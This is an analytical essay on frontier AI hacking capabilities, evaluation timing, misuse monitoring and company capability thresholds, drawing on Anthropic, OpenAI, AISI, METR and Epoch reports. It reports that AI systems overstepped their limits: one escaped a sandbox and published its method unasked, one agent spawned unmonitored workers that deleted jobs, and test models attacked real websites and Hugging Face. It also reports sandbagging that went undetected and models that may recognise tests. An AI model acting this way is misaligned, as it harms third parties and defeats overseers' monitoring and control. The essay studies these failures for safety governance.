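*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff found the model could, when a user directed it to, identify previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It could then write exploits for them, meaning code that uses a flaw to do something the program's designers forbade. The oldest flaw was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The thousand runs that searched OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic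 engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model succeeded 181 times. A month before the announcement, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was true of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's staff had already been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February.

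The figure of 181 overstates the model's range. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, and that the test left out several of the browser's normal protections. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than its predecessors.

Carlini and colleagues also wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They said that the model became better at hacking as it became better at programming, reasoning and working unsupervised. If they are right, its hacking skill closely matches the kind of latent capability that Shevlane's and Anderljung's groups warned about in 2023, except that Anthropic found it before release.

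A harder test shows where the jump occurred. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench from 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that every model tested could trigger the flaws. Opus 4.6 and later models made some progress inside the engine's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage. Only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the sandbox, and it ran code of its choosing for 21 of the 41 flaws. With the same supporting software, no other model ran such code even once. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic and ran the Claude models themselves, but ExploitBench's creators checked the transcripts.

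The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6, the next best, never finished, but the average number of steps completed was much closer, at 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6. We would expect this pattern from the 20-step calculation, although with ten attempts each, luck alone could produce three completions against none.

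The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that nobody could say for sure how it would do against well-defended ones.

### The version that testers saw

AISI's first results came from an early version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded at the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

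According to the research group Epoch AI, the newer version is the one Project Glasswing's partners received on 7 April. This makes part of Anthropic's system card look too reassuring. Outside testers had found that an early version could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, and the card treats this failure as evidence of a limit on how much the model had improved. The version that partners received was later found able to complete AISI's simulated industrial attack.

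The two versions also confused the public debate about whether the model was special. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compares each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview released in April was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). But the early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, so people who had seen only the early version's scores could reasonably conclude that the two companies' models differed little. Several of the older benchmarks also could not have shown a difference, because models already scored near the maximum on them.

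It is less clear whether the trend itself has changed. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could reliably complete doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that faster trend. But Anthropic describes a later internal model, Model 2, as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and saw no jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview (quoted by the blogger thezvi, 2026, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). An assessor therefore has to allow for isolated jumps as well as a faster trend.

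### Doubts about the jump

It is also plausible that Anthropic trained the model heavily on hacking tasks, whatever the company means by "explicitly". Hacking is nearly ideal for reinforcement learning, because there is a huge amount of software to practise on and a computer can check with little computation whether an attack worked. The model's scores also rose more in hacking and programming than in most other fields. This explanation is speculation, and it contradicts the plain sense of Anthropic's statement.

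Some evidence supports Anthropic's side. The company keeps an index of general ability based on hundreds of benchmarks. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, the index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analyst divides the two periods. Anthropic credits the faster rise to advances by human researchers, which it will not describe publicly. A general improvement like that could have raised hacking skill along with other abilities, though it would not rule out additional training aimed at hacking.

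If targeted training produced the jump, the people who chose the training had good reason to expect it, and rivals may be able to repeat it without building a larger model. If general improvement produced it, a similar jump could come in a field nobody had in mind.

It is also unclear whether the model was much better at finding flaws, which is a different skill from exploiting them. Most of the evidence for a leap concerns exploiting. As evidence of better finding, Epoch AI points to the number of serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded, which was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of the model, and perhaps older models would have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them.

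The sceptics' best evidence comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools when Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), a post on his blog, dates the arrival of high-quality security reports to around March 2026, before Anthropic had announced the model. The security startup AISLE also claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program, and curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so neither case settles what would happen with ordinary software.

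Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, and that its advantage in finding them lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. The claim about false alarms doesn't fit well with the results from curl, where four of the five reports were wrong. Taken together, the benchmarks and the maintainers' experience still seem to support the overall conclusion.

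The sceptics' account is in some ways more uncomfortable for somebody worried about latent capabilities. If older models on public sale could already find serious flaws, anybody could have used that ability for months, and few people noticed until a company paid for a very large search.

### When to test again

A developer can measure its safety margin in months, as the time that progress at the recent rate would take to carry a model from its last test result to the capability threshold. Suppose the developer tests every *T* months, and its next model might arrive *J* months ahead of the trend. The margin *M* then has to satisfy

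*M* ≥ *T* + *J*.

*T* covers ordinary progress between tests, and *J* covers an unexpected jump. A developer that tests every version before anyone uses it would catch a jump, but it still needs the margin because tests can underestimate a model and strong safeguards take time to build.

Mythos Preview provides a rough estimate of *J*. On Epoch's central estimate of 7 months, the model would have exceeded a 6-month margin even if the developer had tested the previous model the day before. At the bottom of Epoch's range, 3 months, that margin would have been enough if the last test was no more than 3 months old. At the top of the range, a developer testing every 3 months would have needed a 16-month margin. One model is weak evidence for a general rule, and the next surprise could be larger, but using this estimate is better than assuming that *J* is zero.

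The amount of progress that a margin in months covers also depends on how fast models are improving. Under AISI's November 2025 estimate, a six-month margin allowed for tasks about 1.7 times as long. Under its February 2026 estimate, the same increase would take three and a half months. The developer should therefore set the margin as a test score and, whenever the trend changes, recalculate how much time it allows.

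A weak test can use up the margin before the model goes on sale. AISI limits computing in its standard hacking test so that it can compare results over time, and accepts that this understates what the models can do. If a higher limit would have shown a model completing tasks four times as long, the test has missed two doublings, which is more than nine months of progress at a doubling time of 4.7 months.

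Testing only on set dates would miss many changes. The most obvious reason to test again is further training, even if the model keeps its name. AISI drew this lesson from the two versions of Mythos Preview. The developer should test the version that people will use, including its own employees. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before its staff began using Mythos Preview widely, but it later wrote that it had not known how risky the early versions were. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a restricted computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

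New tools are another reason to watch for change between tests. Only one other model on ExploitBench's scoreboard ran code of its own choosing. It did so for 2 of the 41 flaws, and it needed a company's private supporting software. Anyone testing it without that software would have recorded a zero.

A fall in the price of running a model can matter as much as an improvement in its skill. If the price falls by 90%, an attacker who could afford one attempt can afford ten with the same model. For an attack that works 12% of the time, ten independent attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 72%. This holds only where a failed attempt does not give the attacker away, as when searching published code for flaws.

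When somebody publishes a better technique, or a rival's model unexpectedly succeeds at a task, the developer should try that technique or task on its older models as well as its newest. The curl case suggests that an ability that seems new to the latest model may already be present in older ones, which far more people can use.

Testing on a fixed schedule is still useful as a backstop, because the developer may not hear about a new technique or tool. At AISI's February rate, the length of the tasks models can complete grows by about 56% in three months and nearly sixfold in a year. Testing for hacking ability every three months therefore seems defensible, while testing only once a year does not. Abilities that improve more slowly could be tested less often.

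No developer can run an eight-week laboratory trial every time a price changes. Developers could run a cheap automated test first, then the full set of tests if the score has moved more than expected. The cheap test has to include tasks that current models fail. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's standard set every time, even with a small computing budget, so the set could not have shown further improvement.

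A developer that keeps a margin as wide as 16 months below its threshold will put strong safeguards on some models that turn out to be harmless, and biologists and security researchers will lose useful help in the meantime. This is easier to justify for an ability whose first use could kill thousands of people than for one that causes recoverable losses.

### What monitoring can show

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also watch how people use it, usually with *classifiers*, programs that sort exchanges into harmful and harmless. A blocking classifier stops the answer, while a monitoring classifier records the exchange for someone to review later.

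Anthropic set up monitoring of Mythos Preview for three kinds of request. The first kind, such as help developing a computer worm, is almost never innocent. The second, such as writing an exploit, has some innocent uses but could do great harm. The third, such as looking for flaws in software, is mostly innocent. Anthropic blocked none of them for Project Glasswing's partners, because defending software requires much the same work as attacking it.

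Monitoring is one of the few sources of evidence about what malicious people try to do. Righetti considered the number of people who would attempt a biological attack among the weakest inputs to his estimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattack, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Such cases put a lower limit on the number of attempts, since they include only those that somebody caught.

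Some misuse becomes visible only over time. A cybersecurity blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarises the company's case for keeping usage records for its most capable models for 30 days. A hacking campaign or a weapons project may consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. Anthropic also caught several intruders who were using customers' accounts against those customers, which it could do only by comparing many requests. Customers whose contracts promise that Anthropic keeps no records have reason to object.

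Harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 exchanges in 100 million are dangerous, and a classifier catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging one harmless exchange in 10,000. It raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 1,100 is real. A person or program then has to sort the real flags from the false ones, and will make mistakes as well.

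Monitoring is weakest against the danger from a latent capability. It cannot detect an ability that nobody has used, and when somebody does use it, the classifier may not recognise it because its designers had not thought of it. The developer also cannot see what a user does with an answer afterwards. For a discrete danger, the first clear sign of misuse could come too late to prevent the harm.

### An eleven-month gap

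Anthropic pays outside firms for people to converse with its models and rate the answers. In August 2026 it disclosed that one of its main safeguards against biological misuse, the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons, had not run on the platforms used for this work from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people used these platforms, in about 133 million exchanges. The outside firms had vetted these people, but many of the firms had no screening that could have stopped even the less formidable attackers in Anthropic's threat models.

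The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. The system therefore produced no alarms, just as if nobody had asked for anything dangerous.

Anthropic then had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had typed in those exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from people whose job was to test the safeguards, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the testers' transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both good and bad uses.

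Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the actual risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take sustained work. This is plausible, but the conclusion depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 would miss, and people read only 92 transcripts. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic raised its February assessment of the risk from biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low" because it had not considered these platforms. The company now thinks it more likely that it has other similar gaps.

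In general, an absence of alerts is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong when the monitor might be off. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody on a platform is seeking help with a weapon, and that a working monitor would catch this 90% of the time. An absence of alerts lowers the chance to about 1% if the monitor is certainly working, but only to about 3% if there is a one-in-five chance that it is off. If the monitor is certainly off, the chance is still 10%.

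A developer could regularly send requests that should trigger the classifier through every route people use to reach the model, and check that each one produces an alert. A weekly check on the contractors' platforms would probably have shortened the gap from eleven months to about a week. But this works only for routes the developer has listed, and Anthropic's February report had left out the contractors' platforms.

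Anthropic discovered other incidents by luck or by later searching. In April 2026, an outside tip revealed that a few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to several models, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic closed the route the same day. In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task, and it started further agents that no monitor covered. This came to light only because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. thezvi adds that models in Anthropic's hacking tests broke into real websites in three incidents, which the company noticed only when it reviewed old test runs after similar trouble at OpenAI. The Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress has asked whether Anthropic can confirm that there were no others.

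Part of the difficulty was that Anthropic's monitors read only a small fraction of some kinds of internal traffic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the hacking incidents all occurred in traffic of which the monitors read 0.2%, so a single bad exchange had a 1 in 500 chance of being read. Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents, as it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

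Anthropic looks bad in this account partly because it published so much. The Next Web found no rival that had disclosed anything comparable about its own safeguards, but this does not mean the rivals have no gaps.

### Why open-weight models remove this layer

A developer can do none of this monitoring once it has published a model's weights, because it no longer sees people's requests. It cannot block an answer, close an account or search old conversations after learning of a new danger. A company that rents out computers to run open-weight models can monitor its own customers, but not people who choose to run the models elsewhere.

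Later tests also lose much of their value. If a retest two years after publication shows that a new technique takes the model over the threshold, the result may help defenders prepare, but the developer can no longer restrict the model. *T* in the formula is therefore the whole period during which people might use the copies. A fixed model gains less over that period than the frontier does, because its starting point can't be improved, but it still gains from cheaper computing, better tools and further training by others. The developer has to allow for all of these before publication, so the model needs a larger margin than a closed one.

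Monitoring a closed model may also give less protection once an open-weight model can do the same harm, because a determined attacker whose request is blocked can switch to the open-weight model. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* named GLM 5.3 as an equally capable model that was already free of restrictions such as request blocking, though this was an opinion given without test results.

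## Setting capability thresholds and acting on them

Testing and monitoring are useful only if somebody acts on the results. If a developer waits for an alarming result before deciding what counts as too dangerous, it will make that decision when the product is nearly finished, rivals are close behind and staff hope the model is safe. The usual remedy is to write down in advance a capability threshold and what will happen when a model reaches it.

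### Writing a threshold before anyone needs it

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls a capability a "tripwire" if the developer promises to have certain safeguards in place when a model has it, and to delay the model otherwise. By the end of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed policies of this kind, but with little explanation of how they had chosen their thresholds. Karnofsky proposed some criteria for choosing them.

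A tripwire needs a plausible threat model, in which wide use of the AI without special safeguards would add to the risks society already faces. The potential damage must also be very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, after accounting for society's response to early signs of trouble. AI-assisted fraud might fail this test, because banks would notice the first losses and improve their defences before the damage reached that scale.

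The safeguards must also be hard enough to put in place that the developer needs to commit to them in advance. If a simple filter would remove a risk, the developer can install it as soon as the risk seems possible. It takes much longer to stop determined users from bypassing a model's refusals, to protect the weights from a foreign intelligence service, or to show that a model won't act against its operators.

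Karnofsky adds that the ability should be one that might arrive fairly soon, and that its description should be precise enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making such a weapon. A model that passed could still be useless to a real attacker, but no harder test would be practical, so the developer should act as though the danger were real.

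These are the six tripwires he sketches.

| Area | Ability | Potential damage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chemical and biological weapons | Advising a non-expert as well as a human specialist could | Trillions of dollars |
| Advanced chemical and biological weapons | Raising several mid-level state programmes to the standard of top experts | Possibly worse than natural pandemics |
| General cyber operations | Raising a mid-level state programme to the standard of the best intelligence services | Hard to estimate |
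| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Dramatically speeding up the discovery of valuable flaws | Perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year |
| Persuasion | Dramatically cutting the cost of changing people's views or actions | Hard to quantify |
| AI research | Doing all the work of a top company's research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speeding up progress | Potentially extreme |

Karnofsky considered the case for the two cyber tripwires weaker than the case for some of the others. He thought finding software flaws would become a major danger mainly if attackers gained new exploits faster than companies could fix the flaws.

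The wording of a threshold matters. One early company threshold referred to "meaningfully improved assistance", which two honest testers could interpret differently. Karnofsky's threshold for basic weapons is met if the model's advice would give a person with a college education, moderate time and money, and no deep expertise a substantial chance of success. Testers could still disagree about "substantial", but this wording makes clear who should take part in the trial and what they should attempt.

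OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses similar criteria and adds two more. The harm must be "net new", meaning the same attacker could not already cause it at the same scale and cost without advanced AI. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", which largely restricts the framework to discrete dangers. OpenAI sets two levels for each danger it tracks. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of threat and needs strong safeguards during development as well.

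### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold depends only on what the model can do, whereas a risk threshold depends on how much harm is likely. In the earlier example of a biological weapon, a model known to have the dangerous capability carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic each year. If the developer had promised to keep that chance below 1 in 10,000, its safeguards would have to stop more than nine in ten attempts. With only a capability threshold, the developer would know that it needed stronger safeguards but not how strong they had to be.

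Changes outside the model also affect whether it crosses a risk threshold. If better screening of DNA orders cut the chance that an attempt succeeds from 2% to 0.2%, the risk would fall to the promised limit without any safeguards on the model, even though the model would still be over its capability threshold.

The weakness of risk thresholds is that most of the inputs are guesses. If the chance of an attempt and the chance of its success could each be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the yearly risk could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 4,700 to 1 in 210. The safeguards would then have to stop between 53% and 98% of attempts. A company eager to release its model could choose the lower estimates, and critics would struggle to prove it wrong, whereas they can more easily repeat a capability test.

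Stelling and colleagues favour using both risk estimates and test results. A company would first state the largest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It would then use a risk model to decide how well a model's safeguards must perform once the model reaches a given test score. If the safeguards cannot meet that level, the company stops developing or deploying the model until they can. This seems the best arrangement, because a test result can trigger action quickly and the risk estimate justifies the choice of score. It also makes any later weakening of the standard easier to see.

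Stelling and colleagues examined the policies of twelve companies, and every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition for them.

### When nobody can rule the capability out

A "cannot rule out" finding means that the evidence no longer shows that a model is below a capability threshold. The best-known precedent is from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, before establishing that the model needed them. The threshold was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic technical background. Anthropic had been able to show that its earlier models fell short of this threshold, but not that Opus 4 did. It therefore turned on classifiers that block help with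 such weapons and tightened the security of the model's weights, while it continued to study whether the model had crossed the threshold.

It makes sense to act at this stage because certainty takes so long. A developer can cheaply clear a model that fails easy tests, but once a model passes them, only slow and expensive studies, such as the eight-week laboratory trial with novices, can settle whether it is dangerous. A developer that released the model without safeguards while waiting for the results would be exposing the public to the danger it was investigating.

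Wrongly omitting safeguards can also cost far more than wrongly adopting them. In the biological example, a model with the capability causes 1,000 expected deaths a year, or $8.75 billion in losses at the American value of a life that Righetti used. Safeguards that stop 90% of attempts would be worth about $7.9 billion a year if the model has the capability, and nothing if it does not. If they cost $400 million a year, including the inconvenience to honest users, they are worth having once the probability of the capability exceeds about 5%, so a developer that waited until it was 95% sure would act far too late.

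A rule that requires precautions unless the developer can rule out a dangerous capability has two weaknesses. First, a developer can claim to have ruled out almost anything by testing badly, so it should also have to show that its tests would probably have caught the capability. Second, once models pass the easy tests, every later model may get the same finding that the capability can't be ruled out, which would keep precautions in place for years whether or not they are needed. Setting a date for a harder test would help.

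Deciding to use a safeguard doesn't ensure that it works. Anthropic's classifiers were off on its contractors' platforms from the month the company launched Opus 4 until the following April.

### Astra before its release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the fullest example so far of a company acting on a threshold it had written in advance. The events began in July 2026, when other OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had turned off its usual safeguards for the test.

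OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by immediately pausing runs on its research computers in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. The company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. All this happened during OpenAI's own testing, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered it.

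OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI based this conclusion on tests over the previous few days and on experts' assessments. A model reaches the Critical level if it can create working zero-day exploits of every degree of severity, without human help, for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened system has extra protections against attack. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new strategies for a complete attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

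The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on network access, stronger protection of the weights, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

It is hard to say whether this honoured the commitment. Read strictly, the commitment required a halt only once a model had reached the Critical level, and on 7 August OpenAI had not ruled that out but had not confirmed it either. It also required OpenAI to specify adequate safeguards, which is easier than showing that they work. The threshold, written in 2025, triggered action on time, but the framework set a safeguards standard only for High models and left the Critical one for later. OpenAI was therefore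 still defining its requirements in the weeks when it needed to apply them.

### The evidence that Astra was over the line

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives most of the evidence.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws. Mythos Preview had earlier used 21 of them to run code of its choosing. OpenAI warned that Astra might have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and during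 the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The most relevant test matched the threshold's wording more closely. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, standard research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts found that this copy lacked some normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

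Results from Irregular, the outside security company, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, which involved attacking real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found new flaws affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The published evidence therefore shows fairly clearly that Astra could defeat some hardened systems, and less clearly that it could defeat "many". Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI withheld the product names and attack details in case the flaws were still unpatched. A company that wanted to avoid applying the threshold could have argued that its conditions were not met. OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation, which delayed its product, although the label may also have advertised the model's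 strength.

### The safeguards at launch

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the Critical level and 27 days after announcing that it could not rule that level out. The company had prepared both for malicious users directing the model to attack and for the model attacking on its own initiative.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse malicious users more reliably. On a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not be enough, because if each of ten tries had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI also added classifiers that can interrupt an answer, and it reviews and sometimes closes suspicious accounts. Four outside firms, which had more information than an ordinary user has, looked for ways around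 the combined safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI itself found some workarounds that produced help with exploits, and took measures against them.

OpenAI also restricted Astra's strongest functions, as Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a flaw could be exploited. It completed 92% with Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders that OpenAI opened first to a small group of testers. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits will also block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to repair their own systems (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

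The evidence about what Astra does on its own initiative is harder to interpret. OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident in a test that gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that the lack of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable everywhere, partly because it may recognise tests. Users also have a monitor that can stop a task when Astra appears to exceed its instructions, but OpenAI accepts that harm could occur before the monitor acts.

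OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses a more serious weakness. The company relies partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to perform below its ability in tests, it could do so without detection. OpenAI did not report that Astra does this unprompted, but the result makes any future claim to have ruled out a capability in such a model harder to believe.

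OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient, on the advice of its internal Safety Advisory Group. Only a summary of the report they used is public. OpenAI says the full version contains information that could help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold it, but without it outsiders have to take much of the decision on trust.

### A threshold met by expectation

OpenAI judged Astra by testing an existing model, whereas in November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold based on progress it expected.

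*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which can be met in two ways. The first is that a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that the company could "observe or expect" its rate of progress to double, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years did before. For the second, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

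On 9 November Anthropic published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its planned stock-market listing, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The second statement is compatible with the first because it concerns the whole company's pace rather than a single model.

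A good reason to count expected progress is that faster progress takes time to confirm. If a company needs six months of results to confirm that its pace has doubled, it will have made a year's worth of ordinary progress by then. The problem is worse with OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research. One way to reach that threshold is for AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain this for several months. Three months at that speed would produce fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate. OpenAI also has a leading indicator, an AI agent better than any human research scientist, which could trigger action sooner.

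Direct tests were becoming less useful to Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, models had already reached the top of the company's best tests of research tasks. Anthropic therefore had to rely on the speed of progress, which is hard to measure. In August it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to the unredacted figures and calculated that they implied 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is surely smaller than the error in either number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not.

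METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speed-up was due to AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

The drawback of using expectations is that almost nobody can check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other companies speed up. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic used its forecast to declare the threshold met, but another company could just as easily forecast slower progress and not declare it met. It would help if companies gave an outside evaluator forecasts with numbers and dates, so that somebody could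 later compare them with what happened.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for recording all critical AI development activity, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both staff and models, more ambitious security research, and systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to adopting them unilaterally. The company wrote in its filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

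### Companies as their own judges

One objection to these thresholds is that the same companies write them, decide whether a model has crossed them, and change them. Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria to compare the policies of twelve companies with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the subject cannot fully explain the low scores.

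The scores assess companies' commitments rather than their practice, and they use criteria that members of the same organisation, SaferAI, helped to develop. But the specific findings are harder to dismiss than the total scores. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

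Even when a threshold is clearly worded, someone must choose the test score that counts as reaching it. For Astra's biological abilities, OpenAI introduced three new tests of the Critical level and set provisional limits after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It admitted that setting these limits was difficult. One test involved predicting how well bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of other mammals. The limit was 0.75, and Astra scored at most 0.45. Astra was well below the limit on this test, but for a future model that scored 0.74, the result would depend on exactly where the limit was set.

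Outside reviewers can criticise a company's judgement but not overrule it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. The finding is useful to the public, but it did not by itself require Anthropic to act.

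Self-governance is most vulnerable when companies revise their own commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. thezvi expects that if a model technically crosses a company's threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even then, because otherwise the thresholds aren't commitments.

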